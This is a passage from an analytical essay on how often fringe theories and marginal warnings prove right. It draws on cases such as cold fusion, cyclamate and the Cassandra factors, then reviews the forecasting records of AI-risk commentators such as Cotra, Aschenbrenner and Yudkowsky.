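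**Tests.** Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks, since it needed only ordinary equipment. A group at Texas A&M University reported extra heat. Researchers at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the claim days later when they found that their detector was reacting to warmth. Careful attempts at the California Institute of Technology and at Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann advised, found nothing. By May most physicists had rejected the claim, and in November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process. It recommended against a special programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments.

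An observer in 1994 knew far more about cold fusion than the observer in 1917 knew about continental drift. Many groups had run the decisive experiment. Some still reported extra heat, but nobody had a method that worked reliably for others, and the radiation that should have come with the heat was missing. These problems persisted even though Utah had spent several million dollars on a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991, and Toyota's owners were funding a laboratory in France where Fleischmann and Pons continued their work. A second Department of Energy review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion as the first. Google then paid about 30 researchers to look again, and in 2019 they reported no evidence of the effect.

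Cold fusion and continental drift both lacked a mechanism, faced ridicule, and kept a few loyal supporters. After five years, an observer could have told them apart because cold fusion had failed a fair test and drift hadn't yet had one. Many marginal concerns are more like drift in this respect, because nobody can run the decisive experiment on a danger that would come from future technology, and there may not be 55 years to wait for an answer, as there were with drift.

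### Measured rates for other things

Two histories are too few to give a rate. Researchers have not measured how often fringe theories gain acceptance, but they have measured how often neglected papers later attract attention, laboratory findings become treatments, and published results replicate.

**Delayed recognition.** A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that is hardly cited for years and then suddenly cited often. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) scored 22 million papers on this pattern. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year. The score is the sum of the yearly shortfalls below that line before the peak, each divided by that year's citations, or by one if there were none. A long sleep followed by a high peak gives a high score. The scores showed no gap between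 sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any estimate of how common sleeping beauties are depends on the chosen cutoff. Aghayeva reports an early estimate of 0.01% of papers and says the 2015 study implies a figure at least 100 times higher.

In *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, Van Raan and Winnink (2019) looked for medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. They found 5,247. Nearly 4.3 million others were cited as rarely in the first five years but didn't reach the higher rate afterward, so roughly one in 800 did. Papers that had been rarely cited for twice as long were about ten times less likely to reach it.

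But sleeping papers were mostly neglected rather than rejected. Two that rank high on the list by Ke and colleagues are a 1927 paper by E. B. Wilson on the uncertainty of a proportion and a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Neither Wilson nor Einstein was a fringe figure. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so many began to be cited because researchers in another field found a use for them.

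**Clinical translation.** A much smaller study comes closer to the right design. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) took 101 articles published in six leading journals between 1979 and 1983, each promising a new treatment or means of prevention, and followed the findings until October 2002. Researchers had tested 27 of the findings in randomised trials, with favourable results for 19. Five had led to licensed treatments, only one of which was widely used.

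The sample includes the failures, so it gives a success rate of 5 in 101, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. However, these ideas started with the advantages that fringe theories lack. They also had to pass a different test, since a finding can be true without leading to a safe drug that a company wants to sell. Human trials were about eight times as likely when a paper had an author from industry, which may have as much to do with money as with truth. The choice of which treatments to test in people isn't always well informed either. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tried in animals, which found that the treatments that went on to human trials had worked no better in animals than those that didn't.

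**Replication.** In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals to see whether they would get the same results. Of the 97 studies that had originally found a statistically significant effect, 36% did so again. *The Replication Crisis* (2013) collects earlier figures. Begley's team could not reproduce 47 of 53 prominent cancer papers, and the drug company Bayer found that published data fully matched its own results in only 20–25% of 67 projects. In a test of the best-known psychology effects, 10 of 13 held up.

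These rates depend on what researchers chose to study. Ioannidis gives the example of a small trial that has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If the odds that the effect is real were 1 to 10 before the trial, a positive result raises them to 4 to 10, or about a 29% chance. If a fringe theory starts at 1 to 1,000, the same result raises its chance of being true to only about 0.4%. This is why a handful of early confirmations did little to make cold fusion credible.

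| Study | What it followed | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Raan and Winnink | Medical papers hardly cited for five years | Frequent citation in the next five | 0.1% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | Highly promising laboratory findings | Licensed treatment | 5% |
| Begley's team | Prominent cancer papers | Same result on repetition | 11% |
| Open Science Collaboration | Significant psychology results | Significant again on repetition | 36% |

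The last two rates are probably a fair ceiling for a fringe claim that rests on one small experiment, since such a claim should do worse than published science. They are a poor guide to a theory like Wegener's, where everyone could check the fossils and the dispute was about how to explain them. An experiment can also replicate even though the theory behind it is wrong.

### What a real count would need

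No study appears to have sampled fringe theories when they were first proposed and tracked how many succeeded. Until one does, "most fringe theories fail" and "more succeed than you think" are both reasonable but unquantified impressions.

The hardest part would be finding the theories. Gradowski measures fringeness partly by absence from the journals, so a researcher would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in rejected manuscripts, self-published books and letters to university departments. They would need a rule for when two versions of the Atlantis theory count as one. They would also have to record each claim as originally stated and what would vindicate it.

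The sample would have to be large. If 1% of fringe theories are right, a sample of 100 could easily contain no successes, while a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten. The study would also have to run for a very long time. If it had begun in 1912 and ended after 20 years, it would have counted continental drift as a failure. Judges should be able to answer "unresolved", and should record how much serious testing each theory received. Otherwise Gradowski could fairly object that the theories counted as failures had never been properly tested. A funder could address this objection by choosing some of the theories at random and paying for one good test of each.

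Historians could get a rough answer sooner from lists that already exist. Martin Gardner's *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1957) surveys theories that a well-informed sceptic considered nonsense at the time, including flying saucers, dowsing and homeopathy. Hardly any have since been accepted. American osteopaths are now ordinary doctors, but largely because they adopted standard medicine. Gardner picked easy targets, so his list probably makes the fringe look worse than it was.

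A fairer list would include theories chosen by their defenders. Gradowski's page at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science lists two that may be on their way to acceptance, UFO research and the idea that humans can sense magnetic fields. If she added 20 more, with dates and clear tests, somebody could eventually score them.

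## Early signs that separated true warnings from false alarms

A base rate gives every concern in its reference class the same probability, but some past warnings may have looked more credible than others from the start. If true warnings shared features that false alarms lacked, a funder could use those features to choose among today's marginal concerns. Allan Mazur studied old health controversies with a similar aim. According to the summary of his research grant on Grantome, a database of funded projects, he planned to decide with hindsight which warnings were valid, then search the cases for "hallmarks" that would help people judge new ones.

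### Who raised the warning, and when

Mazur concluded that true and false warnings usually differed early on, most clearly in their source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also more likely to prove true than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. Resources quotes his finding that warnings which sources or journalists had pushed unusually hard were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

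The first two results make sense. A scientist who publishes a weak finding risks criticism from colleagues, and an advocate usually doesn't. During a scare, editors want more stories of the same kind, so they print flimsy warnings they would have ignored a year earlier. The result on hype is less obvious, but people who believe in a false alarm probably promote it as hard as people who believe in a true one.

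The warning about DDT fits the pattern badly. Rachel Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen, with no post at a research institution. Her warning was not isolated either. Readers in 1962 remembered the false alarm over cranberries and the true one over thalidomide. They had also seen mass protests against small doses of poison, from the left over fallout from nuclear tests and from the right over fluoridation. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) shows how much Carson took from the fallout protests, comparing pesticides with radiation throughout *Silent Spring*. By both of Mazur's signs, a careful reader should have trusted her less, yet she was right about the damage to wildlife.

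Carson's opponents used the same reasoning. According to the environmental health network SEHN, Robert White-Stevens of the chemical company American Cyanamid put on a white coat for a CBS television report and said that she was entirely outside the scientific community.

The arguments were no better at separating true warnings from false alarms. Mazur found the rhetoric of the fallout and fluoridation protests almost interchangeable. Both movements objected that leaders were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to traces of something known to be dangerous in large amounts. Scientists came to accept that low doses of radiation can cause cancer, but the case against fluoride at ordinary doses is still unproven. Many commentators treated opponents of fluoridation as cranks, although Mazur doubts that anyone would approve it today on the evidence available in 1951.

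### Turning a sign into a likelihood ratio

"More than twice as often" compares the success rates of two kinds of source. It is not a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how many of the 31 warnings each kind produced.

The counts in this table are invented. Each row keeps Mazur's totals of 18 true warnings and 13 false alarms, and in each row the scientists' warnings were true more than twice as often as other warnings. The last column shows the updated chance of being right for a concern that started at 5% and came from a scientist at a recognised institution.

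| True warnings from scientists | True warnings from others | Likelihood ratio | A 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 3 of 11 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 13 of 16 | 5 of 15 | 3.1 | 14% |
| 11 of 12 | 7 of 19 | 7.9 | 29% |

In the middle row, 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false alarms (23%) came from scientists. The ratio of those rates is about 3.1, which raises a 5% chance of being right to 14%. So Mazur's main result could mean that a good source doubles the odds or multiplies them by eight. A good source does not make an obscure concern more likely than not to be right in any of the three rows.

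Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 52 reports that seemed to be the first to link a drug to a particular harm. Eighteen years after the reports appeared, Venning checked textbooks, databases and government files to see which links had held up. All five reports of deliberate studies had. The other 47 reports were anecdotes, often about a single patient. Venning considered 28 of these convincing on their own, for instance because the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed confirmation, and only seven received it.

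Venning also recorded whether each harm followed from what the drug was known to do in the body. The harm did so in four of the seven reports that researchers later confirmed and in one of the 12 that they never confirmed. The likelihood ratio is 4/7 divided by 1/12, or about 7, which would raise a 5% chance that a report is right to 27%.

That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 19 reports. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to 50, so the 5% could stay the same or rise to about 72%. The ratio also depends on what counts as a known mechanism. Venning mentions two more unconfirmed reports with some basis in chemistry or animal tests. If those counted, the ratio would fall to 2.3, unless some of the other confirmed reports also had such a basis.

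Four of the five reports with a known mechanism were about the contraceptive pill. Researchers studied the pill more closely than most drugs, so a true report about it had a better chance of being confirmed. Even then, doctors took 13 years to generally accept that the pill could cause heart attacks. Some of the 12 unconfirmed reports may also be true, since eight of them describe conditions so rare that nobody published another case.

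The 28 convincing reports can't be used to test how good the signs are, because Venning counted them as true for meeting the criteria, whether or not the criteria work. With them included, 35 of the 47 anecdotes (74%) were correct. Of the 19 that had to be judged by later evidence, 7 (37%) were correct.

### Silence and considered rejection

In the 2015 Slate Star Codex post *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Scott Alexander proposed checking whether other experts had examined a warning and rejected it, or had just ignored it. He recalls becoming interested in AI risk around 2007 and hearing that no legitimate AI expert was worried about it. He checked, and this was mostly true, but he also found no experts who had looked at the question and decided not to worry. They had ignored it because it wasn't their area.

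Alexander contrasts this with the claim that vaccines cause autism. Experts aren't worried about that either, but nearly all of them have an opinion, which is that the claim is false. Similarly, he noted that evolutionary biologists write whole books against creationism, whereas few developmental psychologists had bothered to attack Judith Rich Harris, who argued that parenting style matters much less than people think. He concluded that experts tend to oppose crackpots fiercely but show little interest in more reasonable contrarians.

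Alexander adds that boredom is not "a great heuristic", because astronomers are equally bored by the author of Time Cube, a website about his claim that each day is really four days at once. They may never have heard of him, or may think him not worth refuting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts examine one claim in ten, chosen without regard to whether it is true, and reject 90% of the false claims they examine and 30% of the true ones. A considered rejection then has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers a 5% chance that a claim is true to just under 2%. Silence has a ratio of 1, because the experts are equally likely to ignore true and false claims. Alexander's distinction therefore gives a good reason to doubt concerns that experts have examined and rejected, but almost no reason to give more credence to those they have ignored.

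If experts mostly examined false claims that were becoming dangerous, as they did with vaccines, their silence about a concern would count slightly in its favour. If they mostly examined promising claims, their silence would count slightly against it. Alexander describes a small 1996 study that seemed to show choline, a nutrient, working very well against a hard-to-treat form of bipolar disorder. Other papers had cited it about 110 times, but no one had followed it up. He thinks every field contains hundreds of ignored results like this, and most have probably been ignored because testing them is nobody's job.

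The vaccine scare also counts against Mazur's best sign. It began with a paper in a leading medical journal by doctors at a London teaching hospital, so in 1998 it looked like ordinary research from a recognised institution. Whether experts rejected the claim after considering it was a better guide in that case, but that rejection came only after other researchers had done large studies. Experts also sometimes reject true claims after considering them, as most speakers at the 1926 petroleum geologists' meeting did with continental drift.

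### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both served on the US National Security Council, noticed that investigators often found an expert who had predicted a disaster and been ignored. In *Warnings* (2017), they call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess cursed to see the future and never be believed. They recount seven disasters: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns, an explosion in a West Virginia coal mine, the rise of Islamic State, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. They also look for what the cases had in common.

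The result is the "Cassandra Coefficient", a set of 24 factors under four headings:

- **The warner** is a proven expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible, and who may be anxious or hard to like.
- **The decision-makers** have too many other problems, don't understand the technical details, or can each assume that someone else will act.
- **The warning** describes something that has never happened before or that sounds outlandish.
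- **The critics** have a personal or professional stake in the matter, lack expertise, or say that now is not the time.

Garber (2017) explains in *Warnings*, a review of the book, that Clarke and Eddy want an analyst to judge each factor subjectively. They do not combine the factors into a formula.

Clarke and Eddy chose their cases by working backwards from disasters. Clarke told Big Think that they looked for people who had "accurately predicted some future disaster", so all seven warnings were true. They could count how often each factor appeared among those seven, but without false alarms for comparison they could not calculate a likelihood ratio. An off-putting personality may be common among Cassandras and just as common among cranks. A reader commented under Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article in which Clarke summarises the book, that anyone could start a blog for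 every major city, predict a slump in each, and be right about a few.

Many of the factors explain why officials ignored a warning, not whether it was true. A minister's crowded agenda doesn't affect whether a levee will hold. People find it hard to believe in an unprecedented disaster, but most predictions of one are also wrong. Clarke and Eddy define a high score as a sign that someone is probably right and also in danger of being ignored. A false warning could therefore score high because busy officials have ignored it.

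One of Clarke's tests is more promising. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that true Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, and that nobody succeeds. False alarms should fail this test more often than true warnings. But Clarke was repeating the Cassandras' own accounts, and many people with bad theories also believe that no one has refuted them, so the test would need the other experts' accounts as well.

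Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applies all 24 factors to the warnings about Madoff. Ten supported the warnings, eight clearly didn't, and six were unclear. The reviewer, who picks companies to invest in for a living, would have given the warnings fairly low priority, even though Madoff was one of the seven cases the list of factors came from. The reviewer then started applying the factors to several other warnings, including an old joke warning about "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), and kept arriving at "maybe".

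Bayesian Investor also objects to the chapter on 2008, in which an analyst foresees Citigroup's near-collapse, because thousands of equally competent people are always warning that some company is in trouble. The reviewer ignores most of these warnings because the good ones look too much like the bad ones.

The second half of the book is a small prospective list of seven warnings that were still open in 2017: artificial intelligence, gene editing, rising seas, pandemics, nuclear winter, internet-connected devices and asteroids. The pandemic warning came true less than three years later with COVID-19, though many experts had been expecting a pandemic and there had been one in 2009. Most of the other six have no deadline and are still unresolved.

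### Surviving tests

A warning's early features may matter less than the results of testing it. The evidence for continental drift improved once ships surveyed the ocean floor, while the evidence for cold fusion was discredited within months. The health warning about the sweetener cyclamate is another example.

*Looking Back* (Mazur and Jacobson, 1999) follows the cyclamate case over thirty years. In October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the FDA, described on NBC television how cyclamate deformed chicken embryos. Two weeks later its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, released a study in which 8 of 80 rats developed bladder tumours after eating large amounts of cyclamate mixed with saccharin. The government soon announced that it would ban cyclamate from ordinary food and drink.

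Later research confirmed neither result. Experts decided that injecting a chemical into an egg is a poor guide to its effects in human pregnancy, and feeding tests on mammals found no birth defects. By 1982 researchers had fed cyclamate to various animals in about twenty new studies without finding any cancer, and two attempts to reproduce the original rat study's result had failed. The FDA's own committee concluded in 1984 that cyclamate does not cause cancer.

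A single failed replication would have been much weaker evidence. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, reports that Tyner and colleagues (2026) could replicate only about half of the significant claims they examined, and that many of the failed replications may have missed real effects. If a test has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there, one failure roughly halves the odds that the effect is real. Five independent failures in a row cut the odds to about a twenty-fifth of their original value.

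The trend in the evidence is therefore a good sign to watch, but it emerges late. In 1969 the public had only the evidence of some deformed chicks and eight sick rats. A trend also emerges only for claims that somebody can test and has tested.

### Claims that can fail

The claim that cyclamate causes bladder cancer in rats was specific enough to be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. The vaguer claim that cyclamate is bad for you survived, because as researchers ruled out each harm, others took its place, including shrunken testicles in male animals and raised blood pressure. Mazur and Jacobson write that the sweetener's defenders saw each refuted charge replaced by another, while its critics thought more research might still find a real harm. When they wrote in 1999, a request to lift the ban had been pending for 17 years.

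A specific claim is valuable because people can learn from testing it. If it could easily have failed a test and didn't, it deserves more confidence, whereas passing a test adds almost no confidence in a vague claim. Specificity alone doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. "A flood will hit New Orleans in August" is less probable than "a flood will hit New Orleans", because the first implies the second.

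Clarke's own sea-level forecast was specific enough to check. At the MIT talk, he said that sea levels could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, far more than most experts expected. The sea is now rising by roughly half a centimetre a year, and reaching even 6 metres by 2075 would take an average of about 10 centimetres a year. The forecast therefore looks very likely to be wrong, and tide gauge measurements will show whether it is. A warning that rising seas will be worse than the experts think would have been safer but much less useful, because it would be harder to check.

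### Too many signs and too few cases

Every list of signs so far is supported only by the cases used to compile it. This invites overfitting, or mistaking the accidents of one set of cases for a general pattern. If 24 irrelevant features each occur independently in half of all warnings, any given one has only about a 6% chance of appearing in at least six of seven cases, but the chance that at least one of the 24 does so is 79%. Clarke and Eddy would probably have found common threads among their seven Cassandras even if no general pattern existed.

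Mazur had more cases and included false alarms, so his signs deserve more trust. But 31 cases is still a small sample. Sorting them by two yes-or-no features leaves about eight in each group, and sorting them by five creates 32 possible groups, more than there are cases. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2019), an essay reprinted in the statistics magazine *Chance*, lists conditions that make a finding less likely to be true, including small studies, flexible designs, and testing many relationships with little selection beforehand. Searching old controversies for signs of a true warning meets all three conditions.

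A good source and the absence of an existing scare may also partly measure the same thing. Scientists are likely to publish when their research is finished, whether or not the public is frightened, while advocates and officials may speak up because a scare is already under way. Two independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a 5% chance to 32%. If the second sign merely repeated the first, the chance would rise only to 14%. Nobody has published the counts needed to tell which figure is closer for Mazur's signs.

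Hindsight causes a further problem, because someone who knows that a warning was true may describe its source more favourably. In the cyclamate case, Verrett worked for a government agency but was reporting her own laboratory research, so she could count as either a scientist at a recognised institution or a government source. A scorer who knows that cyclamate turned out to be safe may find the second label more natural. Hansen and Tickner complain, in their chapter for the European Environment Agency, that people who compile false alarms, including Mazur, use different criteria and often don't explain them clearly.

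A better test would not be difficult. Someone could take warnings from after 1971, remove the outcomes, and ask people who don't recognise the cases to score each warning's source and timing. Venning suggested a similar test in 1982, applying the criteria to first reports from 1964 to 1966 to see whether they predict which ones researchers later confirmed. No one appears to have validated any of these lists on new cases. Until someone does, a ratio of 2 or 3 for a good source is a reasonable guess, but it would be unreasonable to multiply several such ratios together.

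### Which signs carry over to AI

Mazur's best sign of whether a warning is true is its source, which is hard to judge in AI. Companies do much of the research because they own the largest models, and many people who study AI welfare or loss of control work for those companies or for institutes whose donors already share the concern. Sceptics and supporters would disagree about whether such an institute's papers are advocacy or normal research.

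It is also unclear whether a company gains or loses by warning about its own product, since the warning may bring regulation but also advertises how powerful the product is. Abbott acted against its interests when it released the rat study that led to the ban on its own sweetener, and the study was still misleading. It makes more sense to look for what made Mazur's scientists reliable, which was probably criticism from people with no stake in the answer. A concern has something like Mazur's sign if it has persuaded some independent researchers who tried to refute it, but not if it has persuaded only people whose jobs depend on it, whatever institution they work for.

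The isolation criterion now counts against almost every AI concern, because the news is full of other AI concerns, so it is little help in choosing between them. Mazur's result on hype is easier to apply to AI. Excitement around AI is neither a reason to believe a warning about it nor evidence that the warning is a false alarm.

Alexander's distinction separates today's three concerns better. Experts have examined AI welfare and disagree about it, whereas they almost unanimously rejected the vaccine claim. Gradual loss of human influence has drawn some detailed criticism, but economists and political scientists have not yet reached a settled verdict. Experts have mostly ignored the concern about very large-scale future suffering, so the probability that it is correct stays about the same.

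The three concerns also differ in how testable they are. If people are gradually losing influence, the share of income that comes from work should fall, and governments should respond less to voters. Researchers can measure both, although other causes could produce the same trends. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer, so they could collect examples of odd behaviour for years without knowing whether the case for AI welfare had become stronger. No one alive today will see whether predictions about the far future come true, so researchers can test only the intermediate steps.

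Supporters of all three can describe how the harm would come about, but with AI that mechanism is usually disputed. In the cases behind Venning's sign of a known mechanism, doctors had already observed the drugs' relevant effects in other patients before anyone suspected the new harm. The closest match in Venning's data is the unconfirmed reports that had a plausible explanation, and Venning thought such arguments were unconvincing without factual evidence.

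## How well the people raising AI concerns have predicted

The record of the person giving a warning may also indicate whether the warning is sound. Matthews gives new claims about AI more credit because the people making them were right before. Some of those people have published dated, numerical forecasts that others can check.

### Cotra, Wildeford and the 2025 survey

Matthews singles out Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of effective altruism and AI-risk circles, and calls their late-2024 forecasts for 2025 "very, very accurate". Both had answered a public survey about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* ranks Cotra third and Wildeford 14th out of 421 people.

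The two did better than most other people who took the survey, but most entrants shared the community's outlook, so those ranks don't show that the community predicts better than outsiders. Half of the entrants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The median answer is better evidence about the community, since nobody selected it for being right.

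| Question | Level in late 2024 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
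| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was accurate on most of the benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. FrontierMath was easier to forecast than the table suggests, because soon after the survey opened OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24%, and anyone who answered later could start from that score. The median revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

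Cotra reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she says she "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion. She still came third, so her rank reflects the difficulty of the questions more than the accuracy of her answers.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on one-year forecasts as those who expected it later. One-year accuracy is therefore almost no help in deciding which group is right about the longer term, which is what most of the large claims about AI concern.

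Cotra also published forecasts for the end of 2026, and several already look too low:

- **Capability.** She expected the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169. By late November it was 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*.
- **Length of tasks.** She expected the best model to complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The evaluator METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours.
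- **Revenue.** She expected $110 billion for the same three companies. Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Parekh puts OpenAI at about $70 billion. Together that is already $151 billion without xAI.

The results for task length and revenue fall within the ranges she gave. She also listed five things AI probably still couldn't do by the end of 2026, and expected to be wrong about one. The list included writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

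These misses support Matthews in one respect. Cotra expected faster progress than most people did, and AI still moved faster than she expected. Outsiders with excellent general records underestimated AI progress by more than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament that included both specialists and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three other benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

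### Aschenbrenner's projections

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Matthews cites its projection that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, companies were on track to spend $650–700 billion, or 25–35% more.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) finds that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true or were on course by May 2026. Aschenbrenner suggested that models would improve enormously if they could work on a problem for much longer before answering, and OpenAI released a model built on that idea about four months later. He also expected electricity to limit data centre construction more than chips would, about six months before a leading energy consultancy published figures pointing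 the same way. Dubach thinks a reader of chip analysts' reports could have worked out many of these forecasts, but still credits Aschenbrenner with real foresight.

The political forecasts did much worse. Aschenbrenner expected the leading American laboratories to join a government project, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition to develop AGI. None of this had happened by May 2026, and the United States had loosened the chip export controls he expected it to tighten. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these forecasts may still come true. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about making AI safe probably looks worst in hindsight. That optimism rested on the view that trained models usually do what their makers meant.

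Other reviewers reached similar verdicts. Jamie Harris had the AI model Claude do most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?* (2026), which found that investment was ahead of the projections and revenue was behind them. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), also written with substantial AI help, grades eight predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The three on track make up 75% of the four with a verdict, but the final rate could be anywhere from 38% to 88% even if every current verdict holds. The scorecard warns that the most concrete predictions were the easiest to grade, which favours numerical claims over strategic ones.

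The prediction graded as wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade. In June 2026, the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading private models. A commenter replied that even that gap was large enough to matter in an arms race, so the prediction was wrong, but not clearly so.

Whether Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI revenue counts as correct depends on timing and wording. He predicted that it would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March, Harris put the best available figure at $60 billion. By late August, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic, the larger of the two, had only $65 billion at the end of July. The forecast was nearly right if it meant the two companies' combined revenue, but too high if it meant a single company's.

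### The Extropians and Yudkowsky

The community's record goes back at least to the 1990s, when the Extropians, the online group whose failed speculation Matthews mentions, discussed much of what people now say about AI and human extinction. Members included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, or machines that build things atom by atom.

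In 1995 Drexler and six other Extropians estimated when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened. Only those seven made the estimates, so the misses shouldn't be attributed to everyone on the mailing list. But if the group gets credit for discussing AI early, it should also lose credit for its members' failed predictions about other technologies.

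Some Extropians wanted to know how well their predictions had turned out. *Re: Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?* (GBurch1, 2001) is a reply to a member who had tried to collect the mailing list's failed predictions but gave up because searching the archive took too long.

Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* made Yudkowsky's early forecasts better known by collecting them in an openly cherry-picked list of mistakes. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

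In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rewrite itself and quickly transform the world. He thought this would take insight more than computing power. AI has since needed vast amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Hanson made mistakes too. He praised a project to program common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

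Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999 and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast anyway because it resembles Yudkowsky's current view that an upcoming technology will almost certainly kill everyone.

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have usually made no big claims. He thought the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. But the shift shows only that people came to accept those views, and they may have been influencing one another.

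Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his views a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and other researchers put them at 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to 45%, gives it a weight of 30%, and gives the other researchers the remaining 70%:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is about double the 10% a funder would use without Yudkowsky, and Ngo argued that a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field.

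Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the exact probabilities can matter enormously. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, while someone who puts the risk from AI below 50% should think it matters in more than half. The same biosecurity grant is therefore more than 5,000 times as valuable by the second person's estimate.

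Garfinkel answered Ngo by separating whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual trust. He did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel said he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. The distinction matters for marginal concerns because originality is a reason to read someone's next idea, but a funder who relies on their estimate of its probability needs that estimate to be accurate.

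Trusting the community also requires choosing whom to trust within it. In 2022 Garfinkel estimated a low to mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, while Yudkowsky's estimate was close to 100%. Both took AI seriously early, so that doesn't help us tell which of them is right.

### How scoring produces 86% or 7%

Studies of older futurists seem to disagree about whether such people can predict at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts that technology will improve at an accelerating rate, has a claimed accuracy of 86%. Luu checked the list of predictions behind that claim and found an accuracy of 7%. Two other projects got results between those figures.

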